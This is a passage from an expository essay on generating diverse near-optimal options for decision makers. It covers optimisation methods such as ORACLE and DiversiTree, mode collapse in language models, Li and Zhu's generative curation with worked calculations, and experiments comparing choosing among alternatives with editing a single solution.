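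A simple precaution is to find the largest and smallest possible value of each quantity within the slack. For a country choosing an electricity supply, this shows how little wind power or how much nuclear power it could have without exceeding the cost limit. But it does not show which combinations of these values are possible.

The method of Turan and colleagues, also called ORACLE, covers combinations by keeping two shapes that approximate the near-optimal set. The inner shape contains only blends of plans the program has already found, and the outer shape contains every near-optimal plan. The program picks the point of the outer shape that lies furthest from the inner one and finds the near-optimal plan nearest to it. It adds that plan to the inner shape, cuts a piece off the outer shape, and repeats. It stops when the gap between the shapes is smaller than a tolerance the analyst sets.

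In the water example at 5% slack, the amounts from sources 2 and 3 are enough to describe a plan, because source 1 supplies the rest. The three plans in the earlier table become the points (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 50), and the triangle between them is the inner shape. No acceptable plan takes more than 100 units from source 2 or more than 50 from source 3, so the outer shape starts as a 100 by 50 rectangle. Its corner at (100, 50) is furthest from the triangle. The acceptable plan closest to that corner in a straight line is (80, 10), on the triangle's sloping edge. The program cuts away everything beyond that edge, and the two shapes then match. Every acceptable plan is therefore a blend of the three that Hop, Skip and Jump found. Hop, Skip and Jump could not have shown this, although it is unsurprising in a problem with three sources.

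Choosing the furthest point becomes very slow in larger problems. *G-ORACLE* (Hajikazemi and Steinke, 2026) proved that this point always lies at a corner of the outer shape, so the program only has to check the corners. The method was tested on a European electricity model with eight quantities of interest, six kinds of generation and two of storage. The original method took more than eight hours to choose a point by the 94th round, while the new version never took more than seven seconds in 247 rounds.

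The guarantee has two limits. It covers only the quantities the analyst selected, so if the analyst selected only total wind capacity, two plans with the same total count as identical even if they put the turbines in different valleys. It also requires that any blend of two acceptable plans is acceptable. This is true of buying water from several sources, but not of choosing between two sewage works, because building half of each would not produce a working plant.

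### Problems built from yes-or-no decisions

For yes-or-no decisions, most software uses branch and bound. The program splits the problem on one decision, such as whether to build a plant at site 8, then splits each half on another decision, and so on. The result is a tree, and the program abandons a branch once it can show that no solution on it will be good enough. The program finds many good solutions during this search, and it can save them in a solution pool.

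Pools take little computation to generate, but their members are often near copies, since solutions on neighbouring branches share most of their decisions. One remedy is to collect a large pool and then select the most different members. Ahanor and colleagues point out that this works only if the pool is varied to begin with. In earlier tests by other researchers, about half the problems had more than 10,000 near-optimal solutions, so the pool contained only the first 10,000 the program found, and the selection could not include any of the others.

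Their own method, DiversiTree, changes the order in which the program explores the tree. It ranks the open branches by a weighted average of how good the solutions there might be, how much the branch differs from solutions already found, and how deep it is in the tree. In the setting they recommend, once the program has collected enough solutions, difference gets 94% of the weight, depth gets 6%, and quality gets none. Quality can be left out of the ranking because the slack is already a constraint, so every solution the program keeps is good enough.

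Ahanor and colleagues tested DiversiTree against ONETREE, a leading program for building solution pools. On problems they had not used for tuning, DiversiTree's sets were between 12% and 190% more diverse, but ONETREE was significantly faster. They also asked each program for ten railway timetables at 3% slack. Only six of ONETREE's ten were distinct, and 68 of the 77 yes-or-no decisions were the same in all of them. DiversiTree returned ten distinct timetables with 23 decisions in common. On average, two of its timetables differed in about 23 decisions, compared with three decisions for two of ONETREE's.

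Those figures ignore the problem's other 320 variables, because the measure counts only yes-or-no decisions. A dispatcher might therefore see a large difference between solutions that differ little by this measure, or the reverse. A program can maximise a measure well even if that measure doesn't suit the evaluator.

A program can also solve the problem repeatedly, each time adding a constraint that the next solution must differ from the earlier ones. Or it can solve for all the solutions at once, using a separate copy of the model for each. Ahanor and colleagues report that when the two approaches were compared for finding a pair of solutions, the sequential one usually took less time and gave nearly as good a pair. They also describe a method by Trapp and Konrad that maximises the ratio of difference gained to score lost, whereas Hop, Skip and Jump gives up as much score as the slack allows.

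Predictive models also come in near-optimal sets. A Rashomon set contains all the models of some type whose prediction error is within a stated margin of the lowest possible. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Suppose two models predict equally well which patients will return to hospital, one from their previous admissions and the other from their postcodes. A physician who knows that the hospital will soon serve a new district may have good reason to prefer the first. Ahanor and colleagues recommend showing a domain expert a varied set of models that fit the data about equally well, so that the expert can pick the one that best matches their intuition. This is reasonable if the intuition deserves trust, but we can't judge that from the models' equal accuracy on past data.

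### Why language models repeat themselves

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, writes by repeatedly drawing the next piece of text at random from a list of possibilities, each with its own probability. Anyone can ask one for ten proposals, but the request comes with no z* and no slack, and the ten answers are often the same answer in different words. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse.

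Part of the explanation lies in how developers train these models. They reward answers that score well with people or automatic tests, and they penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier version. For the usual form of penalty, the ideal result of this training gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is the probability before training, r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers were equally likely before training and earn rewards of 1.00 and 0.95. If β is 0.01, the better answer ends up exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as the other. A planner with 5% slack would have kept both, but this training all but eliminates one of them. With β at 0.1, the ratio is only about 1.6.

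Rewarding two correct answers equally doesn't restore variety either. If one was 20 times as likely as the other before training, it stays 20 times as likely afterwards. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, argues more generally that with commonly used settings, a model with little variety best meets the training objective itself.

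*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on requests that have many good answers. The models gave significantly less varied answers than human writers did. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family, so people who switch to a larger model for better proposals may get fewer distinct ones.

Using several models adds less variety than one might expect. Liwei Jiang and colleagues found in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that different companies' models often converge on the same ideas when answering open-ended questions from real users. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Five proposals from five companies' models may therefore contain only two distinct ideas.

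More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) reviews studies in which even frontier models' outputs are substantially less diverse than people's, especially after extensive training of the kind described above. Two other papers look for where the sameness begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines the later stages of training, and *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces the sameness back to base models, which have only learned to predict text. If base models already produce similar outputs, changing the later stages can solve only part of the problem.

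*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found that answers become much less varied when the model has to put them in a fixed structure. But software that displays proposals side by side usually needs such a structure, so it may be better to have the model write freely first and convert the results afterwards.

### Getting different answers from a language model

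The simplest remedy, which resembles Hop, Skip and Jump, is to leave the earlier answers in the conversation and ask for another that differs from them. Zhang and colleagues found that this produces more varied answers. Unlike Hop, Skip and Jump, however, it does not ensure that the new answers are also good.

Another remedy is to ask for several answers at once, with a probability for each. *Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper by Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, attributes mode collapse partly to the people who rate answers during training, because they tend to prefer text that feels familiar. A model asked for one joke therefore gives the most typical one, but when asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it describes a range that includes less typical ones. In creative writing, this method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. It requires only a change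 to the prompt, with no retraining. The probabilities indicate how typical an answer is, so an evaluator should not read them as quality scores, since a joke with a stated probability of 2% may be either original or unfunny.

Developers can also change how the model is trained. In Diverse Preference Optimization, which Jack Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model writes many answers to each request, and a reward model, a program trained to predict people's ratings, scores them. The model is then trained to prefer the most unusual answer among those above a quality threshold to the most common answer among the poor ones, whereas ordinary training would favor the highest-scoring answer. In their tests, stories became 74.6% more diverse, while their quality stayed about the same as with standard training. Like the cost limit in Hop, Skip and Jump, the threshold only determines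 which answers are good enough, and the method then chooses among them by how different they are.

DARLING, another 2025 method, trains a model by rewarding each answer for its quality multiplied by a measure of how much its meaning differs from the model's other answers. Tianjian Li and colleagues found that this produced better and more novel writing than training on quality alone, and also improved results on competition mathematics. But an answer with half the quality of another and twice the difference earns the same reward, so the method sets no minimum quality. This is a drawback for option sets, because someone choosing a contract or a medical leaflet would probably want every option to meet a minimum.

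### When there is no score to check

All the optimisation methods rely on a number to judge whether a solution is good enough. Some tasks done by language models also have one, such as the running time of a program the model is asked to speed up. A developer can keep every version that passes the tests and runs within 5% of the fastest (the slack), then select the most different ones as the option set.

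For an essay, a policy or a garden design, a reward model usually replaces a measure such as cost. A program could generate a hundred answers, treat the highest score as the optimum, and keep every answer within some margin of it. But that margin is hard to interpret. Few people could say whether a different essay is worth giving up 0.3 reward points, whereas a town can decide whether a different sewage plan is worth an extra $100,000 a year.

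NoveltyBench measures quality and difference together. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that NoveltyBench sorts a model's answers into groups of equivalent answers, using a method based on 1,100 pairs that people had judged, and counts the groups. Its score assumes that after each answer, a user asks for another with probability p. If p is 0.8, 64% of users reach the third answer. Good answers add more to the score if they come early, and repeats add nothing. The score is a useful summary of a whole set, but a set with a high score can still contain a bad answer, so the score does not replace checking each one.

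Measures of variety can mislead unless the answers are also checked for quality. *Sampling More, Getting Less* warns that raw diversity means little when many of the answers are poor, because nonsense can also be very diverse. But a strict quality check that relies on average taste may remove the one proposal that a particular person would have loved. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models match people's ratings less well on answers about which people disagree, and those are the answers for which a person's own choice matters most.

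The check should therefore be strict about faults that would rule out an answer for anybody, such as code that doesn't run, a false claim or a missed requirement, and lenient about everything else. Some of the proposals that pass will be mediocre, and the evaluator will have to spend more time rejecting them as the number of options grows.

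## How different the options should be, and how many to show

A program that can find hundreds of near-optimal plans still has to pick the few that the evaluator will see. A more varied set is more likely to include a plan the evaluator loves, but its plans also tend to score worse, and the evaluator has to read every plan shown. *Balancing Optimality and Diversity* (Li and Zhu, 2024, since revised) turns this trade-off into a calculation. Its method, generative curation, trains a program to generate small sets whose best member is likely to suit the evaluator. If the evaluator rejects the whole set, the program generates another.

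### What a set of options is worth

Let l(A) be how desirable option A really is to the evaluator. Li and Zhu split it into two parts:

l(A) = Y(A) + U(A)

Y(A) is the option's expected desirability, given its modelled score. U(A), the residual, is how much better or worse the option turns out to be because of value the model leaves out. The planner has no access to the residuals, but they average zero. It helps to measure both parts as percentages of the lowest cost. A residual of 4 then means that the evaluator would accept an extra cost of 4% to get the option's unmodelled value.

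A planner who can show only one plan should show the one with the best modelled score, because every plan's expected residual is zero. With two plans, unmodelled value matters because the evaluator can take the one with the higher residual. The average of the two residuals is still expected to be zero, but the higher one exceeds that average by half the gap between them. A second plan with an equally good score is therefore worth half the expected gap. If the two residuals always rise and fall together, there is no gap, and the second plan is worth nothing.

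The same reasoning works for larger sets. If all the options have the same modelled score and the evaluator always picks the best one, the set is worth that score plus the expected maximum of the residuals. Li and Zhu assume that the residuals follow a joint normal distribution. Suppose each has a standard deviation of s, and any two have a correlation of r. Each residual then consists of a part common to all the options and a part peculiar to that option. The common part can't help the evaluator choose. The peculiar parts have a standard deviation of s√(1 − r), so showing m options adds

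s · √(1 − r) · e(m)

where e(m) is the average size of the largest of m independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. According to Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the same average is useful in sports and breeding, where people also want to know how good the best of a group will be.

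If s = 4, five near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.95 add 4 × 0.22 × 1.16, or about 1.0. Five varied options with a correlation of 0.2 add 4 × 0.89 × 1.16, or about 4.2. Even if the varied options cost 1% more on average, the evaluator gains about 3.2, three times as much as from the near-duplicates. The true gain is slightly higher because an evaluator who knows the costs will also consider them.

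### Options that look different but are redundant

Two options are redundant when their residuals are highly correlated, even if they look very different. If a resident cares only about lorries passing the school, a plan with six treatment plants and a plan with nine offer no real choice when both send lorries past it. Moving a single plant to the other side of town might offer one. A program that measures difference by counting changed plants would overstate the first difference and could understate the second.

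The formula assumes that every pair of plans has the same correlation. When the correlations differ, using their average can overstate the gain. Suppose a set of four plans consists of two pairs of exact duplicates, and the two pairs are unrelated. The average correlation between plans is one third, and the formula gives a gain of 3.4 when s is 4. But the evaluator has only two distinct plans to choose from, which give a gain of 2.3. An earlier version of Li and Zhu's paper measured diversity by the average correlation. In the current version, the program instead draws the residuals many times from their assumed distribution and averages the largest residual from each draw, so duplicates don't raise the result.

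### The return to a larger set

With s = 4 and an evaluator who makes no mistakes, the gain grows with the number of options as follows.

| Options shown | Gain from near-duplicates (r = 0.95) | Gain from varied options (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 6.7 |

Variety matters far more than the number of options. Matching two varied options would take about fifty near-duplicates. The gain from each new option also falls quickly. With varied options, the second adds 2.0, the third 1.0 and the fifth about 0.5, while going from ten to twenty adds only about 0.1 per option. Doubling the gain from a set of five would take about sixty options.

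A planner can use these figures to decide when to stop adding plans. If preparing and discussing one more plan costs the town the equivalent of 0.4% of the plan's cost, the fifth plan is worth showing, but the sixth is not. In practice, time often limits the number. Li and Zhu mention a police districting project in which the analysts could present no more than five plans. If the program is fast, the first set matters less, because people can keep asking for more, as San Francisco's policymakers did with the school schedules described in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*.

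The gain never falls in this table, because an evaluator with perfect judgement can ignore a bad option. Real people make mistakes and get tired, so the best number to show is probably lower than the calculation suggests.

### Balanced, extreme and space-filling sets

The best way to spread out the options depends on how the evaluator's opinion changes from one plan to the next. Li and Zhu work out the best spread for several patterns of change, assuming the options all have about the same modelled score and the program draws them at random.

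A balanced set is best when the plans fall into types and the planner has no reason to single out any type. Suppose a town has 900 near-optimal plans with one large works and 100 with several small ones, and the evaluator cares only about the type. Li and Zhu prove that the program should draw each type equally often, regardless of how many plans are of that type. If the program shows five plans, uniform sampling, which gives every near-optimal plan the same chance, would draw only plans with one large works 59% of the time. Drawing the types equally often would produce five plans of the same type only about 6% of the time. A planner who already knows the types can include at least one plan of each.

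An extreme set, drawn only from the two ends of a scale of plans, is best when the evaluator's preference runs steadily in one direction that the planner doesn't know. For example, some councillors want a sewage system as centralised as possible and others want the opposite, so none of them would choose a plan in between. An extreme set is also approximately best for any preference that changes smoothly and very slowly along the scale. But many people like compromises. When Li and Zhu computed the best spread for preferences that can rise and fall along the scale, the options clustered at both ends and in the middle.

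A space-filling set covers the whole scale, with more options near the ends. It is best when preferences are rough, meaning that a small change in the plan can noticeably change the evaluator's opinion of it. Preferences over sites for a treatment plant along a river might be rough, since one site may be next to a playground and the next behind a warehouse. Li and Zhu prove the result for sets of two options. At a medium level of roughness, about half the draws fall in the top or bottom 5% of the scale.

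These cases also show that uniform sampling is optimal if every plan would add the same expected value to a set drawn uniformly from all of them. This is true if the evaluator's opinion of one plan doesn't help predict their opinion of any other. It is usually false when the plans lie along a scale, because the plans at the ends have fewer similar plans and so add more. Uniform sampling is therefore reasonable for a planner who knows nothing about what the evaluator might care about, but most planners know something about this.

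### Measuring diversity by distance

Most programs that build option sets use distances between solutions, not residuals. *Modelling Diversity of Solutions* (Ingmar, Garcia de la Banda and colleagues, 2020) provides a general framework. The modeller writes a distance function that suits the problem, sets the slack, and chooses how to combine all the pairwise distances into one figure, usually their sum or minimum.

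One example from Ingmar and colleagues is the layout of a chemical plant. A large rack of pipes runs through the plant, and the side a piece of equipment stands on can affect maintenance access, which the objective ignores. They therefore measured the difference between two layouts by counting how many pieces of equipment switch sides. With 5% slack and 20 pieces of equipment, the program returned three clearly different layouts.

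Choosing a distance measure means guessing about correlations. Counting the equipment that switches sides makes sense if engineers' opinions of two layouts diverge as more equipment moves across the rack. So a planner who uses distances still faces Li and Zhu's problem of guessing what matters to people. But an engineer can object to a count of switched equipment because the pumps matter and the tanks don't, which is much harder to do with a table of correlations.

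A poor rule for combining distances can do more harm than slightly wrong distances. Suppose five plans lie on a scale from 0 to 100, and the program maximises the sum of the squared distances between them. Plans at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 have a sum of 31,250. Two copies of the plan at 0 and three copies of the plan at 100 have a sum of 60,000, so the program returns the duplicates. In an earlier version of their paper, Li and Zhu proved that maximising this sum on a single scale leaves only two distinct plans, a result they called counterintuitive.

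Maximising the minimum distance between options prevents duplicates, but the minimum depends only on the closest pair. The sets {0, 1, 33, 66, 100} and {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} have the same minimum distance, although the first set is far more useful.

A planner also can't use the minimum distance to decide how many options to show. Ingmar and colleagues generated plans for a city's water reservoirs one at a time, each as far as possible from the plans already found. The minimum distance was about 202,000 for two plans, 116,000 for five and 79,000 for twelve. Adding a plan can never increase the distance between the closest pair, so by this measure, adding plans never improves a set. The expected maximum rises as the set grows, and the planner can weigh that gain against the evaluator's time.

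The same experiment shows that a planner can't get a varied set just by running the optimiser again. Ingmar and colleagues ran the software repeatedly with different random seeds and picked the most varied results, but the minimum distance was only 43,000 for five plans and 27,000 for twelve. They note that different seeds do not guarantee a uniform sample, so true uniform sampling might do better.

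Recommendation systems often combine quality and difference in one formula. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a standard version, which adds up the predicted relevance of the items on a list and subtracts λ times the similarity of every pair. It notes that pairwise similarity is only one notion of diversity and that λ hides trade-offs that differ between users. A planner would also struggle to say what a λ of 3 means. In Li and Zhu's calculation, s determines how much score to give up for variety. People can discuss s more easily because it represents how much the omitted considerations are worth compared with cost.

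Distance rules remain common in new systems. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) describes a program that recommends companies to acquire or customers to target, with a written reason for each. The program keeps a new recommendation if it is novel or if it is better than its nearest neighbour among those already kept. This builds a large and varied archive, but someone still has to decide which five recommendations an executive should read.

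### Tests with simulated preferences

Li and Zhu tested generative curation on three artificial problems: a curve with one peak, a bumpy surface, and a knapsack problem, in which the program fills a bag of limited capacity from ten items. The program showed 20 options each time, and a simulated evaluator with randomly drawn residuals chose the best. Li and Zhu measured regret, the gap between the most desirable option that exists and the most desirable one in the set, and averaged it over 50 trials.

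| Method | Regret, curve | Regret, bumpy surface | Regret, knapsack | Diversity, bumpy surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative curation with a neural network | 0.005 | 0.573 | not tested | 0.875 |
| Generative curation by repeated search | 0.002 | 0.695 | 0.049 | 0.849 |
| Best modelled score only | 0.261 | 1.70 | 0.696 | 0.004 |
| Best modelled score with random noise | 0.159 | 1.44 | 0.440 | 0.295 |
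| Greatest distance between options | 0.110 | 1.41 | 0.424 | 0.901 |
| Random options | 0.215 | 2.21 | 1.31 | 0.979 |

On the bumpy surface, the random sets were the most diverse and had the highest regret. The distance method also produced more diverse sets than generative curation, but had about twice the regret, presumably because its options had worse modelled scores or differed in less useful ways. So more diversity is not always better, even by Li and Zhu's own measure.

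Generative curation had a large advantage in these tests because the simulated evaluator's residuals came from the distribution the program assumed. The results show that the program solves the problem as Li and Zhu state it, but they can't show whether real people's opinions follow such a distribution.

### The Atlanta police districts

Li and Zhu's most realistic test concerns Atlanta, where the police department divides the city into six patrol zones made up of about 80 small areas called beats. The modelled score is the variance in workload between zones, which should be as low as possible. The police had rejected the map with the lowest variance because its boundaries cut off access to some highways.

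In *Data-Driven Optimization for Atlanta Police Zone Design*, Zhu, Wang and Xie describe a real redesign in which they offered the police three candidate plans that moved similar beats. After several rounds of discussion, the police chose one that moved only four beats, helped one zone focus on a surge of crime at its centre, and left two well-functioning zones alone. Atlanta adopted the plan in March 2019, and the variance in workload was 43% lower over the next year than over the year before.

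That fall doesn't show that the police gained anything by choosing, since all three candidates were meant to balance the workload. The reasons for the choice are more informative. People who know a city can have good grounds for preferring one of several similar plans, so even a set with little variety can be worth showing. However, a model could have counted the moved beats, and Zhu and colleagues had already limited the number to six.

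For the later test, Li and Zhu had no record of what the police thought of other maps, so they simulated the preferences. Their program showed five maps at a time and needed an assumed value for s. With a value of 1, all five maps were identical. At 10, the maps varied much more and their workloads were only slightly less even. At 50, the maps varied more still, but the workloads were noticeably less even. The program had the lowest regret of all the methods when the assumed value was between 10 and 1,000. The paper gives the true value as 10 in one place and 100 in another, but either way, a guess ten times too high still worked well.

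Li and Zhu suggest that the method could work in practice because one of the program's maps closely resembles the plan the police adopted. This is weak evidence because some resemblance is to be expected. Zhu worked on both projects, and both programs minimised the same variance while limiting how many beats could move. Also, nobody asked the police to choose from the new maps.

The simulated preferences were also rather strange. By the formula Li and Zhu give for the knapsack problem, two selections that differ in one item have a correlation of 0.14, and two that differ in two items have a correlation of 0.02. The Atlanta test measures difference in the same way, and moving one beat to another zone counts as two changes. The simulated police chief therefore has almost unrelated opinions of two maps that differ in a single beat, so almost any five distinct maps count as varied. The test supports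 showing distinct maps with good scores, but it provides little evidence about how different those maps should be.

### If the assumptions are wrong

The planner has to guess both s and the correlations before the evaluator sees any options. In the earlier example, five varied options gained 4.2 and cost an extra 1. If the planner is wrong about what matters, and the true correlation is 0.95, the gain is only about 1.0 and the extra cost cancels it. The same happens if the correlation is 0.2 but s is 1 instead of 4. Including the optimum in every set limits the loss, because the evaluator can still choose it.

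A planner could improve some guesses by asking a few residents to rate plans from earlier projects, then checking whether people who like one plan more than expected from its cost also like another. Planners who can't do this could sort the near-optimal plans into types that residents would argue about, and show the cheapest of each. They would have to judge which differences matter, but they wouldn't need numbers to do the sorting.

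The residuals may also not average zero everywhere. Li and Zhu acknowledge that an unknown bias for or against some kinds of plan would break their assumption. If the cheapest sewage plans tend to put treatment plants in poor neighbourhoods, and the model leaves this out, the plans with the best modelled scores are systematically worse than they look. The planner should then allow more slack than the calculated amount, or add the missing consideration to the model.

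Li and Zhu also note that a normal distribution leaves little room for extreme surprises, such as a map that cuts police cars off from the highway. But the case for variety doesn't depend on this distribution. Suppose each plan has a 50% chance of a fatal flaw that the evaluator would notice. If the flaws are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five plans is sound. If the five plans are near-duplicates that all share the flaw or all lack it, the chance is still 50%.

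Finally, the calculation assumes that the evaluator takes one option unchanged. Li and Zhu accept that people may adopt only part of a recommendation and change the rest. When one part of a plan is easy to change, asking for that change may help the evaluator more than seeing four other plans.

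## Choosing among alternatives compared with editing one solution

If a resident likes a sewage plan except for one treatment plant, they can ask for a local edit instead of looking at four other plans. A local edit changes one part of a solution and keeps the rest. People already work this way with architects and chatbots, so anyone who recommends an option set has to explain why it is better than showing the optimum and asking what to change.

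Whether editing one plan works better than choosing among several depends mostly on how the parts of a plan fit together. Editing works well when a plan has a few separate faults that the evaluator can name, but badly when changing one part spoils the others or when the first plan limits what the evaluator thinks to ask for.

### When good plans are far apart

Suppose a town has three northern and three southern schools that share the same buses. Three schools start early and three start late, so each bus can make two trips. The buses cost 100 if the northern schools start early and 101 if the southern schools do. Moving any single school to the other start time raises the cost to 108, because four schools then need buses at once. Every other mix of start times costs at least 108.

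The town allows 5% slack, so it will accept any timetable that costs up to 105. The computer shows a councillor the cheapest one, in which the northern schools start early. The councillor objects that children in the north would have to walk along an unlit road before dawn, and asks for a later start at the school with the worst road. That change raises the cost to 108. They try the other two northern schools, get the same result, and conclude that the town can't afford a later start in the north.

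In fact, it can give all three northern schools a later start for one unit more than the minimum. But that timetable changes all six schools, and for anyone changing one school at a time, the first change produces a timetable the town would reject. The councillor could change several schools at once, but there are 64 possible timetables, and the councillor can't tell from the first one which others are close to the minimum. Seeing both good timetables together would have made the choice obvious.

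The result depends on how the computer handles the request. If it moves one school and keeps the other five in place, the timetable costs 108. If it treats the later start as a constraint and replans everything, it finds the timetable that costs 101, but it may also undo parts of the plan that the evaluator liked. Here, a councillor who asked about one school gets six new start times. The more of a plan the evaluator insists on keeping, the harder it is to reach a very different one.

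Some problems have no such gaps. A town buying water from several sources, for example, can move gradually from one acceptable plan to another without exceeding the cost limit. Gaps appear when a plan contains yes-or-no decisions or parts that work well only together, as most timetables and sewer networks do.

### Putting the change into words

Choosing a plan only requires the evaluator to point at it, while editing one requires them to notice what is wrong, think of a change that would help, and describe it. A plant operator who senses trouble in a layout may manage only the first of these steps. They can still reject that layout and choose another from the set, but a rejection isn't enough to edit the layout because it doesn't specify which pipe to move.

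The computer then has to interpret the request correctly. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a chatbot that turns ordinary sentences into settings for optimisation software. The food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway tried it on past data for assigning orders to couriers. In one case with 449 orders, the user asked for a plan that minimised delivery delay. The chatbot gave delay 80% of the weight, which produced a plan with a total delay of 288 minutes. The user asked it to reduce the delay further and find the minimum, and got the same plan. When they repeated the request word for word, the chatbot raised the weight to 90% and the delay fell to 285 minutes.

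The chatbot used the setting that matched the original request only when the user asked for the "lexicographic method", which gives one objective absolute priority. The delay stayed at 285 minutes, so the misreading did little harm beyond wasting the user's time. But few people who want their dinner sooner would know to ask for this method. Ceyhan recommends showing users the settings so they can correct them, which helps those who understand the settings.

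A request in words contains detail that a choice lacks, which can matter for a system that learns from its users. But the evaluator may be unable to put the request into words, especially when it draws on tacit knowledge.

### Staying close to the first proposal

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgements to stay near their starting point. An evaluator who starts from a plan with six treatment plants will probably ask to move or shrink one of them, and is less likely to ask whether the town could manage with two.

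Designers have a similar problem, called design fixation. In experiments that Jansson and Smith published in 1991, designers worked alone on problems such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Those who were also shown pictures of an existing solution with deliberate flaws tended to repeat its main features, including features that contradicted their instructions, even when the researchers told them to avoid those features.

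These people were inventing solutions, whereas an evaluator mostly judges them. The comparison still seems fair for editing, because proposing a change involves a little design work. If the options are chosen carelessly, five similar plans could limit the evaluator's ideas almost as much as one.

### Experiments with people

People who see only one proposal may also rate it too highly. In *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right* (2006), Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues asked 48 students and recent graduates to test a control panel for heating and cooling a house. The researchers drew three versions on cards, all with the same functions, and a person played the part of the computer. Twelve people tried all three versions, and the other 36 tried one each, twelve per version. Everyone gave ratings out of ten.

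| Version | Average rating when seen alone | Average rating when seen with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Round dials | 9.08 | 8.13 |
| Drop-down lists | 8.83 | 8.39 |
| Timelines and sliders | 7.92 | 6.89 |

All three ratings were lower when people saw the alternatives, although the difference for the drop-down lists was not statistically significant. None of the 36 people who saw only one version rejected it, while three of the twelve who saw all of them rejected one. An evaluator who asks for a few small changes to a single plan may therefore be accepting a plan they would have rejected if they had also seen a better one.

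Tohidi and colleagues think people who see only one design hold back criticism because they don't want to disappoint whoever made it. If that is the whole explanation, the effect may be weaker when people judge a computer's plan in private. But the alternatives also gave people a standard of comparison, as they did for the students in Hsee's experiments, and this should help people judge a computer's plans too.

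The researchers had also expected people who saw three versions to suggest more improvements, but they found no significant increase in substantial suggestions in the 24 sessions they analysed in detail. For the timelines, the average number of negative comments rose from 1.9 to 5.1, while substantial suggestions went from 2.0 to 1.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparing versions helped people find faults but not suggest how to fix them, which is good evidence that editing takes more than judgement.

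Another experiment varied when designers received criticism. In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (Dow, Glassco and colleagues, 2010), 33 people designed a web advertisement for a magazine. Everyone made five drafts and a final version, with the same amount of time and criticism. The serial group received criticism after every draft. The parallel group received criticism on the first three drafts together, then on the next two together.

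The final advertisements ran on the social network MySpace, where those from the parallel group received 445 clicks per million showings, compared with 398 for the serial group. Magazine editors and advertising professionals gave the parallel group's advertisements an average score of 24.4 out of 50 and the serial group's 21.7. Independent raters found the serial group's drafts more alike, and one serial designer said, "I pretty much stuck with the same idea."

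The advantage is modest and is based on only 501 clicks and 33 designers. Variety may not be the cause, because designers with more varied drafts did not get more clicks. Dow and colleagues suggest that the parallel group learned more about design by comparing several criticisms side by side. Criticism may also be easier to take when it concerns three drafts instead of one, since eight of the 17 serial designers described the feedback as negative and none of the parallel designers did.

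*Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* (2022) also found that working on several designs in parallel led to better results and wider exploration. The participants seemed largely unaware of these benefits, so asking evaluators whether they want to see more plans may be a poor way to find out whether more plans would help them.

In both studies, the participants made the designs themselves. *MGA* (Brill, Flach and colleagues, 1990) is about choosing a computer-generated solution. It presents experimental evidence that people working with a computer make better decisions when they see a few different alternatives than when they see a set of similar ones, such as an analyst might produce by changing the model's numbers slightly and solving it again. Both conditions involved several alternatives, so the comparison concerns diversity. The evidence is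 relevant to editing because someone who makes a series of small changes to one plan also ends up with a set of similar plans.

*Choice Over Control* (Dang, Goller and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that comes closest to comparing choosing with editing. Its 129 participants, recruited online, each wrote five short texts using five versions of a text editor. One version offered no help. The other four used GPT-3, an early large language model, to suggest how the text might continue. These showed either one suggestion or three, with or without a box where the writer could tell the model what to suggest.

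When writers had three suggestions and a box for typing instructions, they preferred choosing a suggestion to giving instructions. They used the box mainly to ask for inspiration, topics or facts. Writing instructions took effort because people had to learn how to phrase them and had to interrupt their own writing. Writers accepted suggestions more often when they saw three than when they saw one, but this gap was smaller when they could use the box, so instructions could partly replace choice.

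Of the experiments discussed here, only this one separates the effect of more suggestions from the effect of instructions while keeping the people and the model the same. But telling a model what to write next is not quite the same as asking it to change a finished solution. The main findings are also about what people preferred and accepted, so they don't show that choosing gave people better texts. Reading three phrases takes a few seconds, while reading three sewage plans may take an afternoon, and models now follow instructions far better than GPT-3 did. Each of these differences could make editing more attractive than it was in this experiment.

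A true test would give two groups the same problem, software and amount of time. One group would choose from five finished plans, and the other would start with the optimum and ask for changes. People who did not know which method produced each plan would then judge the results. None of these experiments did this, so the claim that choosing leads to better results than editing is based mostly on reasoning.

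### When editing works better

Suppose a plan has ten parts, and each part has a 20% chance of a fault that only the evaluator can see. The average plan has two faults, and only about 11% of plans have none. If the evaluator can fix each fault without disturbing the other parts, they need two edits on average. If they can only choose, the planner has to show them 21 unrelated plans for a 90% chance that at least one has no faults.

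Here the parts are independent, so each change is worth making on its own, unlike in the school bus example, where the six start times depended so heavily on one another that no single change was. A wrong date in a leaflet or an access lane that floods can also be fixed on its own, and a planner who responds to the wrong date by producing five new leaflets wastes the evaluator's time.

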